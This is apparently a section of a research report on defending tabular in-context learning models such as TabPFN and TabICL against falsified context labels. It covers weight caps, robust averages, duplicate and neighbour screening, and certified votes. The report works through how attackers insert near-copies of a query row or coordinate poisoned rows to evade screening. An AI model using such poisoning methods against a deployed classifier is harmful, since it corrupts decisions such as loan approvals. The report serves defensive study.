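If one row can decide a prediction, an obvious defence is to cap the weight of any single row. The operator can do this without knowing which labels are false. But the rows with the most weight are often the most informative, so the cap also weakens correct predictions.

### Capping the vote

A *weight cap* cuts every weight above a chosen level t down to t, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one again:

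wᵢ′ = min(wᵢ, t) / [min(w₁, t) + … + min(wₙ, t)]

After rescaling, the capped rows have a share somewhat larger than t. Call this largest share c. Flipping a row changes the score by twice its weight, so m flips change it by at most 2mc. If the weights stay fixed, a prediction with a capped margin of M′ therefore survives any m flips when

M′ > 2mc

The condition also holds for more than two classes, because one flip can narrow the winner's lead over any rival by at most 2c. A margin is never larger than 1, so the guarantee can cover m flips only if c is below 1/(2m). Covering five flips therefore requires every row to have less than 10 per cent of the vote, even when all the rows agree.

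In the ten-row example used to calculate flip numbers, row 1 has 40 per cent of the vote and one flip overturns the prediction. The table shows what happens when the operator caps the weights at different levels.

| Weights cut at | Largest share after rescaling | Margin | Flip number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.01 (all rows equal) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |

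With a cut at 0.20, the attacker must flip rows with more than 26 per cent of the vote, and the heaviest row has only 25, so one flip is not enough. With a cut at 0.10, the heaviest row has less weight, but the margin is also smaller, so two flips are still enough. No cut raises the flip number to three. Even when all rows count equally, the vote is six rows to four, and two flips reverse it.

A cap can also change a prediction when nobody has falsified anything. In the loan example from the first section, row A (repaid) has 73 per cent of the vote, and rows B and C (defaulted) together have 26 per cent. Any cap that leaves row A with less than about 47 per cent changes the prediction from "repaid" to "defaulted". Whether this change is a mistake depends on how much one very similar loan should count.

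In TabPFN-3.5, the cap should apply to the final averaged weights. By default the model combines eight estimators with six attention heads each, so every prediction comes from 48 sets of weights. Capping each set separately gives the same guarantee but also reduces the weight of rows that dominate one head but have little weight overall.

### Higher temperatures and more neighbours

Raising the softmax temperature T spreads the vote without a hard limit. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, no row can have more than e^(R/T) times the weight of another. In a context of n rows, the largest share is therefore at most

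1 / [1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/T)]

For 1,000 rows and R = 10, this limit is 96 per cent at T = 1, 13 per cent at T = 2 and 1.2 per cent at T = 4. The limit depends on R, so it guarantees a fixed maximum weight only if something also bounds the scores.

A cap leaves the proportions among the lighter rows unchanged, while a higher temperature also shifts weight towards the least similar rows. In the loan example, doubling the temperature from 2 to 4 lowers row A's share from 73 to 50 per cent. But it also lowers the share for "repaid" from 74 to 58 per cent, and flipping row A still overturns the prediction.

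Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, calculated the best temperature for a simplified attention model that predicts numbers from linear relationships. If the model's training data had features with a variance of one, the best temperature is approximately

T = a + (σ²/b + ad)/l

where l is the number of context rows, d the number of features, a the variance of the features, b the variance of the linear coefficients and σ² the variance of the random label errors. Noisier labels call for a higher temperature, but the effect fades as the context grows. With a = b = 1, ten features and 1,000 rows, raising σ² from 0 to 1 raises the best temperature only from 1.010 to 1.011.

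Demir and Doğan found the same tendency in the language model Llama2-7B, which answered science questions with six worked examples in its prompt. The best temperature rose with the number of examples that had wrong answers. Neither result is much evidence about an attacker who falsifies the labels closest to one query, because those errors don't average out over a long context.

A wider Gaussian kernel has the same effect as a higher temperature. Nearest-neighbour voting gives a firmer limit. Each of the k neighbours has 1/k of the vote, however close it is, so flipping m labels changes the score by at most 2m/k.

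Using more neighbours helps most against errors spread evenly over the table. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) cites an experiment in which nearest-neighbour accuracy fell by only about 20 per cent as the noise level rose to 90 per cent. Accuracy probably held up because random wrong labels split the opposing vote among many classes. An attacker would avoid that split by giving all the false rows the same label.

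### What spreading the vote costs

The best evidence on the loss of accuracy comes from KernelICL, a version of TabICL that Miftachov and colleagues modified to end in an explicit kernel vote. They replaced the neural network in TabICL's readout with a learned projection and a kernel, then trained the whole model further on 5,000 batches of 64 synthetic datasets. KernelICL also processes each context row a second time as if it were a query, so that identical rows get identical vectors and distances between vectors are meaningful. As a control, the researchers gave another copy of TabICL similar training but kept its neural-network readout.

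The researchers measured how concentrated the weights were by their *perplexity*, which is e raised to the entropy of the weights. It equals five when five rows share all the weight equally. Relative perplexity is perplexity divided by the number of context rows. The tests covered 55 two-class datasets with between 645 and 109,099 rows each. "Tuned" in the table means the researchers chose the kernel width or the number of neighbours for each dataset by cross-validation.

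| Readout | Accuracy | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabICL, one estimator | 83.05% | – |
| Neural network (control) | 82.91% | – |
| Gaussian kernel, tuned | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Gaussian kernel, default width | 82.81% | 37.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

Replacing the readout barely reduced accuracy, and the most concentrated vote was the least accurate. In a context of 1,000 rows, a relative perplexity of 11.9 per cent corresponds to about 119 neighbours. If those neighbours voted with a margin of 0.5 and their vectors stayed the same, the prediction would survive any 29 flips, whereas with five neighbours, three flips are always enough to overturn it. Spreading the vote too far lowers accuracy, however, to about 70 per cent when all context rows count equally.

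These results are encouraging for a defender, but they don't show how much accuracy a cap would sacrifice. Perplexity measures the overall spread of the weights and can be high even if one row dominates. For instance, if one row has 30 per cent of the weight and 999 others share the rest equally, the relative perplexity is still 23 per cent. The accuracies are also averages over datasets, and a few close neighbours may matter much more on some datasets than on others.

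The extra training also let KernelICL adapt to its new readout. A finished model can't adapt this way if an operator caps its weights without retraining it. For example, making the layer-9 attention weights of TabPFNv2 equal without retraining ruined its accuracy. A moderate cap should do less harm, but how much less needs to be tested.

A cap would probably also limit rows that should carry a lot of weight. In Alparslan's experiment, for instance, correctly labelled copies corrected most of TabPFN-3.5's wrong predictions, and they would correct fewer with a cap.

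### Medians and other robust averages

Statisticians often replace the ordinary average when some of the data may be false. Three common replacements are:

- The *weighted median* is the value s that minimises w₁|y₁ − s| + … + wₙ|yₙ − s|. It stays within the range of the genuine labels as long as false rows have less than half the weight.
- The *trimmed mean* discards a share α of the weight at each end of the range of labels and averages the rest. It stays within the range of the genuine labels if false rows have no more than α of the weight.
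- The *Huber estimate* minimises w₁φ(y₁ − s) + … + wₙφ(yₙ − s), where φ(u) is u² when |u| is at most δ and 2δ|u| − δ² when it is larger. The pull of any row is then at most 2δ times its weight, however extreme its label.

All three are useful in regression, where an attacker could otherwise enter an enormous number as a label. But in a vote between two classes they never change the winner. If the labels are 0 and 1, the weighted median is simply the majority label. If S is the share of the vote for label 1, and α is smaller than either class's share, the trimmed mean is

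(S − α) / (1 − 2α)

which is above one half exactly when S is. The Huber estimate treats the two labels symmetrically, so it too ends up on the side of the majority. A lender who replaces the weighted average of "repaid" and "defaulted" with any of these has the same flip number as before.

The *median of means* divides the rows into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. This can change the predicted class, because a heavily weighted row influences only its own group's average. The partitioned contexts used for certificates are based on the same idea.

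Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, compared several of these methods for kernel regression. They require a kernel that has upper and lower limits inside its window and is zero outside it. Their experiments used K(u) = 2 − |u|, so no row in the window can have more than twice the weight of another. With 50 rows in the window, one row can have at most 2/51 of the total weight, or about 4 per cent. But if only one row falls inside the window, it has all the weight.

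For the Huber estimate, the error at the worst point in the table is at most a constant times

δq/(Nhᵈ) + h + (ln N)/√(Nhᵈ)

where q is the number of false labels, N the number of rows, d the number of features and h the width of the kernel. The first term is the damage from the false labels. It shrinks as the kernel widens, because Nhᵈ is roughly proportional to the number of rows in the window. The second term is the error from averaging over less similar rows, which grows with the width, and the third comes from ordinary noise.

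When the attack is the main source of error, the best width is proportional to (q/N)^(1/(d+1)), and the worst-case error shrinks at the same rate. Zhao and Wan prove that no other method can do much better. The error falls slowly when there are many features. With ten features, reducing the number of false labels to a tenth lowers the worst-case error by only 19 per cent.

The method also fails if false labels become the majority in one place. In an example with 10,000 rows and one feature, each prediction used about 1,000 rows. With 250 false labels around each of two points, the Huber estimate stayed close to the true curve. With 1,000 around each, it followed the attacker. The other methods had their own weaknesses:

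- The median of means, with 20 groups, did no better than ordinary kernel regression. Even the smallest attack, with 500 false labels, put about 25 in each group when they were spread at random.
- The trimmed mean coped with small attacks spread at random over the table, but not with concentrated ones, because it trims the same share everywhere.

Zhao and Wan correct the estimated curve so that it never rises or falls faster than a set rate. The correction uses the surrounding labels to remove spikes, and it worked against all three of their attacks. It assumes that outcomes change gradually with the features, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of features. Their two-feature experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 points, and a grid with 20 points per feature would have about 10 trillion points for ten features.

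### Making attention itself more robust

A robust average could also replace the attention steps inside a model. In *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tried this on language and image models. One of their methods multiplies each item's kernel value by an extra weight, which is small for items that lie far from the bulk of the data:

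output = Σⱼ ωⱼ vⱼ K(q, kⱼ) / Σⱼ ωⱼ′ K(q, kⱼ)

Here q is the query, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of item j. The weight ωⱼ reflects how typical the key and value are together, and ωⱼ′ reflects how typical the key is alone. Another method draws random subsets of the items and uses only the subset whose average kernel value is the median.

They tested the language models by replacing words with a meaningless token and measuring how well the models predicted the next word. The measure is again called perplexity, but here it describes the models' uncertainty about that word, so lower is better.

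| Attention | Clean text | Text with replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| Best reweighting method | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Median of subsets | 34.7 | 52.1 |

The gains on images were smaller. Under one standard attack that makes tiny changes to the pixels, reweighting raised accuracy from 41.8 to 44.5 per cent.

*ProTransformer* (2024) describes a later method that needs no retraining. It measures how far each value lies from the current output, gives distant values less weight, and repeats the calculation. In a two-class label vote that starts from the ordinary average, this would favour whichever class already leads, even if that class is wrong. The method could help only in earlier layers, where the vectors combine features and labels.

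A copy of the query row with a wrong label is harder for robust attention to detect than a meaningless word, because its features are genuine and many other rows have the same label. Only the combination is unusual. Han and colleagues altered words and pixels rather than labels, so their results don't show whether robust attention would detect such a row.

### Several copies, several allowances

A cap of c applies to each row separately, so k false rows can together hold up to kc of the vote. With a cap of 20 per cent, three falsely labelled copies of the query row can hold 60 per cent. A tighter cap means the attacker needs a few more rows, but it also reduces the margin of every prediction.

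When Nassiri and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of the context in their backdoor attack, or 40 rows out of 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL classified every altered malicious record as benign. If an attacker used that many rows, a cap on each row's weight would have to be 1.25 per cent or lower to keep those rows from holding a majority of the total weight.

The operator could instead make identical rows share a single allowance. But the attacker could then change each copy slightly, so the operator would have to decide how similar two rows must be to count as one. Sharing would also weaken genuine duplicates, which were the best protection against false copies in Alparslan's experiment.

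### False labels that act before the vote

Joint label processing is a more basic problem, because a false label can shift the weights of genuine rows before any cap applies. Alparslan's measurements of TabPFN-3.5 roughly indicate the size of this effect. The table shows the average vote shares in overturned predictions, and the share the wrong label would have if the operator deleted the false copies from the final vote and kept the other weights in proportion.

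| | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| False copies | 31% | 72% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 45% | 24% |
| Genuine rows with the true label | 23% | 4% |
| Wrong label's share without the copies | 66% | 86% |

Even if their own votes had not been counted, the false copies would have left the wrong label well ahead. This suggests that capping the final vote would fail to restore many of these predictions. The figures are ratios of averages, so some individual predictions would recover. A cap could also help if a few heavy rows held most of the genuine weight behind the wrong label.

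In TabICLv2, which has no vote to cap, a false copy overturns predictions by turning the query row's vector towards the wrong class. The same could happen in KernelICL, because its vectors also depend on the labels, so its widely spread vote may protect it much less than the calculation with 119 neighbours suggests. Miftachov and colleagues did not test KernelICL with false labels.

The operator could try to limit the attention weights in every layer. Making all the weights equal clearly lowers accuracy too much, as the tests on TabICLv2 showed. A milder limit might lower it less, and training the model with the limit in place might reduce the drop further.

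### Reweighting hubs

A row can stay below the cap in every prediction and still influence many of them. To protect overall accuracy, Biloš and colleagues propose "hub-aware context reweighting", but they list it as future work and give neither a formula nor a test. No one seems to have published a test of it by early December 2026.

One simple version would divide each row's weight by aᵢ, the average weight it receives over many queries:

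wᵢ′ = (wᵢ/aᵢ) / (w₁/a₁ + … + wₙ/aₙ)

The software package *scikit-hubness* (2019) includes several methods for reducing the influence of hubs in nearest-neighbour search. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* mentions a noise model suitable for generating test data, in which a row's chance of having a false label depends partly on how near it is to other rows.

This kind of reweighting could make targeted attacks easier, though. A false copy of one unusual query row is close to that query and to little else, so its average weight is low. If a hub receives 1 per cent of the vote on average and the copy 0.05 per cent, dividing by these averages raises the copy's weight relative to the hub's by a factor of 20. An operator who reweights hubs should measure how often attacks on single predictions succeed, as well as the loss of overall accuracy.

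## Screening the context for wrong labels

Screening tries to find false labels, whereas a weight cap only limits the damage they do. Screening can happen when rows enter the table or just before each prediction. The checks that need the least compute compare rows with each other, while those that need more run the model again.

### Searching for duplicates of the query row

The simplest check is to search the context for rows with exactly the same feature values as the query row. It needs no model or threshold. When Alparslan applied it to the copy attack, it found every poison row, but it also raised false alarms for an average of 2.1 per cent of test rows in clean contexts.

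Three datasets account for almost all of these false alarms. The rate was 29 per cent on a mammography dataset, 19 per cent on a wine dataset and 9 per cent on a spam dataset. It was practically zero on 19 of the 30 datasets, including the credit one. The mammography alarms probably come mostly from a single common combination of values, since one query row had 708 genuine duplicates in a context of 2,400 rows.

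At the average rate, a lender that decides on 10,000 applications a month would have to review about 200 genuine ones. The lender could review fewer by ignoring alarms when all the duplicates have the same label, because clean duplicates almost never had different labels outside the mammography data. But a false copy is usually the query row's only duplicate, so this rule would also ignore most attacks.

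The check looks only for exact copies, so it misses near-copies. Suppose the new applicant in the loan example has an income of 40 and the attacker writes 40.1 in the false copy. With the Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the altered copy keeps 99.5 per cent of an exact copy's kernel value, but the check misses it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that a little random noise defeats any filter that discards repeated rows.

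The operator could instead search for all rows within some distance of the query. With a distance of 0.5, an attacker can place the copy just outside that range and keep 88 per cent of the kernel value. With a distance of 1, the attacker keeps only 61 per cent, but the check also flags row A, which is genuine. Neither version reliably detects pure label flipping, because relabelling an existing row creates no new duplicate.

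### Comparing each row with its neighbours

A false label often disagrees with the labels of similar rows. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, use this to repair labels automatically. Their algorithm has two settings, the number of neighbours k and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1:

1. For each row, find its k nearest neighbours among the other rows, normally by plain distance between feature values.
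2. Find the most common label among those neighbours and the share of them that have it.
3. If the share is at least η, give the row that label. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. If desired, repeat until no label changes.

The table shows how this works for five loans that were all repaid. It uses k = 3 and η = 0.5, so each row takes the majority label of its three nearest neighbours by income. The attacker has falsified one label in the first case and two in the second.

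| Income | One false label | After one pass | Two false labels | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | repaid | repaid | repaid | defaulted | repaid |
| 39 | repaid | repaid | defaulted | repaid | defaulted |
| 40 | defaulted | repaid | repaid | defaulted | repaid |
| 41 | repaid | repaid | defaulted | repaid | defaulted |
| 43 | repaid | repaid | repaid | defaulted | repaid |

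The algorithm repairs the single false label because all three neighbours of that row are labelled "repaid". In the second case, the attacker controls two of the three neighbours of the genuine row at 40, so the algorithm relabels that row as "defaulted". It does the same to the rows at 38 and 43. After one pass there are three false labels instead of two, and a second pass restores the attacker's labels. If every pass updates all rows at once, the labels keep alternating between these two states.

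Setting η = 1, which requires all the neighbours to agree, would still repair the single false label. In the second case it would do no harm but would leave both false labels in place.

Paudice and colleagues tested the relabelling algorithm on a linear classifier with three datasets (breast cancer, handwritten digits and spam), using 100 training rows at a time. Their attacker chose the flips that most increased the error. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped and no defence, the error rose to about three to six times its clean level. With relabelling, the error stayed close to the clean level on two datasets and rose very slightly on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

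The attack in this experiment favoured the defence, because the most damaging flips for a linear classifier tend to lie far from the boundary between classes, where nearly all the neighbours have the correct label. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated rows to future work. They also chose k with a validation set that the attacker couldn't alter, and an operator may not have one.

*Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (2024) describes a later version of the same idea that raises an alarm as well as restoring the label, and uses it against random flips. Random flips are easier to repair because they rarely form a local majority. Neither study tested a model that predicts from a context.

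For the copy attack, we can calculate how much protection the check would give. If the attacker writes b copies of the query row, each copy has the other b − 1 among its nearest neighbours. When k is odd, the copies outvote the genuine rows once

b ≥ (k + 3)/2

With k = 5, the check corrects the labels of three copies if their genuine neighbours all have the true label, but four copies keep their false labels and can cause the check to relabel genuine rows next to them. With k = 9, the attacker needs six copies. The check therefore forces the attacker to use a few more rows.

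### False alarms on small classes and near boundaries

Neighbour comparison relies on similar cases having the same outcome. Where outcomes are mixed, it flags correctly labelled rows. Paudice and colleagues expect this to affect both classes about equally, but that is true only if the classes are about equally common there.

Suppose a group of applicants with similar incomes and debts default independently with the same probability, and the check gives each applicant the majority label of five neighbours. The table shows how many genuine labels this check changes.

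| Probability of default | Genuine defaults relabelled | Genuine repaid loans relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1% |
| 30% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

At a default rate of 10 per cent, relabelling would erase nearly every default in the group, and the model would predict almost no risk for these applicants. Even if all five neighbours had to agree, relabelling would still erase 59 per cent of the defaults.

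If a class is rare enough, the algorithm relabels all its rows, whatever their features. Each context from the card-fraud dataset in Alparslan's experiment contains only four fraudulent transactions. With k = 7, a fraudulent row has at most three fraudulent neighbours, so the algorithm would relabel all four as legitimate. This problem doesn't show up in the three datasets that Paudice and colleagues used, because the smaller class makes up at least 37 per cent of each.

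An operator can avoid most of this damage by checking a mismatched row's source instead of changing its label automatically. There can still be too many alarms to check, because in the group with a 10 per cent default rate, about 11 per cent of all genuine rows disagree with the majority of their neighbours.

### Leaving out one row at a time

The operator can check more directly whether a prediction depends on a single row. They remove the most-attended row from a copy of the context, run the model again and compare the two predictions. They then put the row back and repeat the test with the next most-attended row.

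Koh and colleagues describe an early, similar check for trained models, called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). It compares a model trained on trusted data with one trained on the same data plus the row in question, and rejects the row if the two models differ significantly. Paudice and colleagues note that measuring each row's impact this way scales poorly. With in-context learning, each test takes one more prediction instead of one more training run. At about one second per prediction, removing each of the 20 heaviest rows for 10,000 applications would take about 56 hours of processor time. That would be practical for a lender but probably too slow for a network traffic filter.

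Testing only the heaviest row would miss some attacks. On the wine dataset, for example, a single false copy was the heaviest row in every TabPFN-3.5 estimator for only 14 per cent of the predictions it overturned. TabICLv2 has no voting weights to rank the rows by, so the operator would have to choose candidates another way, such as by distance from the query.

Leaving out a row works better against inserted rows than against flipped labels. Removing an inserted row restores the original evidence, but removing a row with a flipped label takes away the false vote without bringing back the true one. Suppose a clerk changes row A in the loan example from "repaid" to "defaulted", which changes the prediction to "defaulted". When the operator removes row A, the prediction stays "defaulted" because rows B and C then hold 95 per cent of the vote, so the check raises no alarm.

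The operator can instead flip the heavy rows' labels one at a time, as in the earlier test of which rows matter. If one false label caused the wrong prediction, flipping it back restores the original context, so the test finds that label if its row is tested. But the test also raises a false alarm for every clean prediction with a flip number of one. In the ten-row example used to calculate flip numbers, removing row 1 leaves the prediction at "positive", but flipping its label changes the prediction.

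Both tests measure influence, which a row can have whether its label is true or false. In the clean loan example, row A is the only close match that repaid, and removing it changes the prediction from "repaid" to "defaulted". The alarm would be the same if row A were a forgery. Correctly labelled rows can also correct errors, as the copies did in Alparslan's experiment, so discarding every influential row would bring those errors back. The alarm narrows the search to a few rows, but the operator has to check them against information outside the table, such as the payment records for row A.

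Removing one row at a time can also miss false rows when there are several. If the attacker writes three copies, removing one leaves two, which are usually enough to keep the prediction wrong. Judging from the success rates for two and three copies, this would happen in roughly 93 per cent of the successful three-copy attacks on TabPFN-3.5 and 84 per cent of those on TabICLv2. Testing every group of three among the 20 heaviest rows would find the copies if all three are among those 20, but it takes 1,140 runs, or about 19 minutes per query row. It would also produce more false alarms, since many sound predictions depend on some group of three rows.

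### Why outlier detection misses flipped labels

Many data-cleaning tools look for unusual feature values. Cinà and colleagues explain that these tools rely on poison rows standing out from the rest of the data. Label flipping gives them little to find because, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, it adds no strange-looking artefacts.

One detector that Koh and colleagues studied scores each row by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour and ignores labels, so flipping a row's label does not change its score. Hubs, the rows that are near neighbours of many others, tend to lie in dense regions, so this detector is especially unlikely to flag them.

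Another detector measures how far each row lies from the average of its labelled class, but it can still miss a hub. Suppose there are 20 independent features with a variance of one, and the class averages are four units apart, so the best linear rule misclassifies only about 2 per cent of rows. A typical row is about 4.5 units from its own class average. If an attacker relabels a row at the average of one class, it is four units from the average of its new class, closer than most of that class's genuine members.

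### Attacks that take screening into account

Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker who plans for outlier detection can defeat it even with inserted rows. The attacker added poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of a linear classifier's training set. The defender then used one of five detectors to remove the most unusual 5 per cent of each class. Error still rose from 3 to 24 per cent on a spam dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on a set of film reviews.

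The attacks place the false rows close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal to detectors that a small group of rows can influence. They also search for the most damaging feature values that will pass the remaining detectors. For a linear classifier with two classes, the researchers prove that if the set of acceptable rows stays fixed, the attacker can put all the false rows at two points, one per class, without weakening the attack.

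These figures don't apply directly to label flipping, because the attacker also chose the features. When the researchers took genuine test examples, flipped their labels and added them to the training data, the attack was much weaker. They conclude that an attacker seems to need control of the features to mount a highly damaging attack on a screened model. But they measured the overall error of linear classifiers, not the effect of flips aimed at one prediction of a model that relies on nearby rows.

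The lesson about coordination applies more directly. Four slightly different false copies would escape the duplicate check and outvote the genuine rows when k = 5, and they would usually still outvote them if any one copy were removed. Alparslan tested only exact copies, so we don't know how often near-copies would overturn a prediction, but very small changes to the features would probably make little difference.

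Researchers have since mostly looked beyond simple filters. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) likewise reports that attackers can easily defeat these filters by clustering or optimising the false rows. It lists alternatives such as data augmentation, adversarial training and limits on gradients. It also notes that existing defences tend to reduce accuracy, cover only some attacks, need too much computation on large datasets or lack guarantees. Many of these alternatives change how a model trains, so an operator cannot apply them to a context that the model never trains on.

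Some filters have done better. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Sever, which removes the rows with the most unusual gradients, looked promising against a newer attack, although that attack had not been designed to evade it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) argues that researchers should test defences against attackers who know how they work, and that work on poisoning had done this less rigorously than work on altered inputs. Researchers should also test methods for screening contexts against such attackers before anyone relies on them.

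### Controls around the table

An attacker can adapt to every check on the data, so it also matters who can write to the table. Alparslan argues that write access to the source of a context amounts to access to the model's predictions. Staff who don't need to record cases should have read-only access, and the same limits should apply to the software that assembles the context. The lender could also sensibly require two people to confirm each loan outcome, so that a clerk couldn't falsify the records closest to their own application without help.

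The operator should also log the context behind each prediction, along with its source and the state of the software that assembled it. If an attacker later deletes a false row, the log still shows what the model received. The log may also deter an attacker who knows about it. Storing the full context for every prediction could take a lot of space, but a database that keeps old versions of its rows can reconstruct the context from a timestamp.

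A history of the table would also let the operator check whether recent changes affect a prediction. Koh and colleagues mention a 2008 method that uses the time at which each row entered the training data and assumes that an attack is confined to short periods. With a live context, the operator could run the model on the current table and on last week's version, then examine the rows that changed in between if the predictions differ. This takes only one extra prediction and can expose several false rows at once, including rows with flipped labels. However, an attacker who knows the query row early enough can make the changes more than a week ahead, so that both versions contain them, and genuine new rows will sometimes change a prediction too.

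Monitoring overall accuracy can't replace these controls. If a model makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 10 per cent, the number of errors varies by about 30 by chance, so one more error would go unnoticed. Loan outcomes also take months or years to arrive, and rejected applicants never produce one. The operator may also calculate accuracy using outcomes from the same table that the attacker can falsify.

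Official guidance supports several of these measures. According to Alparslan's summary, NIST recommends access controls, data validation and proof of the data's origin and integrity to defend against targeted poisoning. NIST also proposes connecting language models to untrusted sources only through defined interfaces, to protect the models from instructions hidden in the material they read. The same approach would suit a context assembled from several databases.

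The rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cover software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 15(5) requires these systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the technical safeguards must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err and to manipulation of the training data. The article does not mention a context, and a clerk with permission to edit the loan table is not obviously an unauthorised third party, but neither gap is a good reason to leave the context unprotected.

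The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and deferred the dates for high-risk systems. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards meant to help companies comply. A draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* in iTeh's catalogue, covers the same attacks as Article 15(5) and likewise describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset.

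## Proving how many wrong labels a prediction withstands

An attacker who knows how a screening method works can often evade it. A certificate proves that a given prediction stays the same no matter which rows the attacker falsifies, up to a stated number m, so it holds whatever the attacker knows.

The operator calculates the certificate from the table they have, which may already contain false rows. The certificate is still valid, because if no set of up to m changes to this table can alter the prediction, then correcting up to m false rows can't alter it either, and the model would have made the same prediction from the clean table. That prediction could still be wrong, so researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test rows that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for m changes.

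### Nearest-neighbour votes

A plain nearest-neighbour vote is easy to certify, because flipping a label changes one vote and nothing else. Each flip shrinks the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most two. If the lead is g votes and ties go to the runner-up, the largest number of flips that the vote is certain to withstand is

m = ⌈g/2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is one less than the flip number.

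The bound also holds if the attacker can add or delete rows. A false row placed next to the query pushes out the farthest of the k neighbours, which may have voted for the winner. Deleting a neighbour lets in the next nearest row, which may vote for the runner-up. Either change can shrink the lead by two. In a *radius vote*, which counts every row within a fixed distance of the query, adding or deleting a row changes the lead by one. A lead of 20 in a radius vote therefore withstands 19 insertions but only nine flips.

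Jia and colleagues prove the bound for both kinds of vote. The proof requires a fixed rule for choosing between equally distant rows, since a random choice could change the neighbours without any attack. The distances must also not depend on the labels, so the bound does not cover the nearest-neighbour version of KernelICL, which compares vectors that contain label information.

They tested the votes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. With k = 5,000, a unanimous vote withstands about 2,500 changed images. When an attacker could change 1,000 MNIST images, the radius vote's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than that of bagging, which takes a vote among classifiers trained on random samples of the data. Larger neighbourhoods lowered accuracy on clean data but made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the attack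 grew. On CIFAR-10, features from the pretrained image model CLIP raised the nearest-neighbour vote's certified accuracy by 43 percentage points for attacks on 500 images.

Part of the radius vote's advantage comes from certifying several predictions together. If the predictions in a group all have different labels, each existing row can support at most one of them, so an attacker who removes m rows can't weaken every prediction by m votes. Certifying predictions together raised certified accuracy on MNIST by 15.1 points at 1,000 changes. A lender would gain less, because a group can contain at most two predictions when there are only two possible outcomes.

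The bound also assumes that k is fixed. Many programs choose k by testing different values on the table itself, so a false row far from the query can change the prediction by changing k. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) includes this step when testing whether removing up to n rows could change the prediction. Trying every possibility is rarely practical, since even 1,000 rows and n = 3 give about 167 million sets to remove. The paper's program first tries to prove quickly that the prediction is safe. If that fails, it rules out most of the sets and searches the rest for one that changes the prediction.

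The program can therefore also prove that a prediction is *not* robust. On CIFAR-10 with n = 150, it settled every test case, proving each prediction either robust or fragile, while the method of Jia and colleagues settled 10 per cent. The definition covers only inserted rows, because removing a row with a flipped label does not restore its true label.

A lender could use a certified vote alongside a tabular foundation model. The system would decide automatically only when both give the same label and the vote is certified against m changes. It would send all other cases to a person. An attacker who falsifies at most m rows could force a review, but could not obtain an automatic decision that differs from the clean nearest-neighbour vote.

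### Splitting the context into parts

Other certificates work for any predictor, including one whose weights shift when a label changes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe one that takes three steps:

1. A fixed hash function, which turns each row's contents into a number, assigns every row to one of several parts.
2. The model makes a separate prediction from each part.
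3. The most common prediction wins.

A false row can corrupt only the part it is in. With 50 parts and a vote of 41 to 9, an attacker who corrupts 15 parts can narrow the vote to 26 to 24 but cannot change the prediction. A sixteenth corrupted part would produce a tie. The proof holds whatever effect a false row has within its part, so joint label processing doesn't weaken it.

The hash must depend only on the row itself. If the operator split the table by row number, inserting one row could move many others to different parts. The hash should also ignore the label, because otherwise flipping a label can move the row to another part and corrupt both parts. The model must be deterministic, and any rescaling of a part's features must use only that part's rows.

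In Alparslan's attack, five copies of the query row overwrite five random rows. If the hash uses only the features, all five copies end up in the same part. The overwritten rows can come from five other parts, so the attack changes at most six parts. If the copies are slightly altered, they can end up in different parts, and the attack changes at most ten. A vote of 41 to 9 would withstand either version.

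The drawback is that each part contains fewer rows. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show how much this can matter. The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are classified correctly and certified.

| Method | Parts | Accuracy of one part | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from one part only | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
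| Labelled images from one part only | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Labelled images from one part only | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| All images, labels from one part only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| All images, labels from one part only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| All images, labels from one part only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

In the upper rows, using more parts weakens the defence because the individual predictions become too unreliable to produce large majorities. The lower rows apply only to label flipping, where the attacker can't change the images, so every classifier can safely learn features from all of them and needs labels only from its own part.

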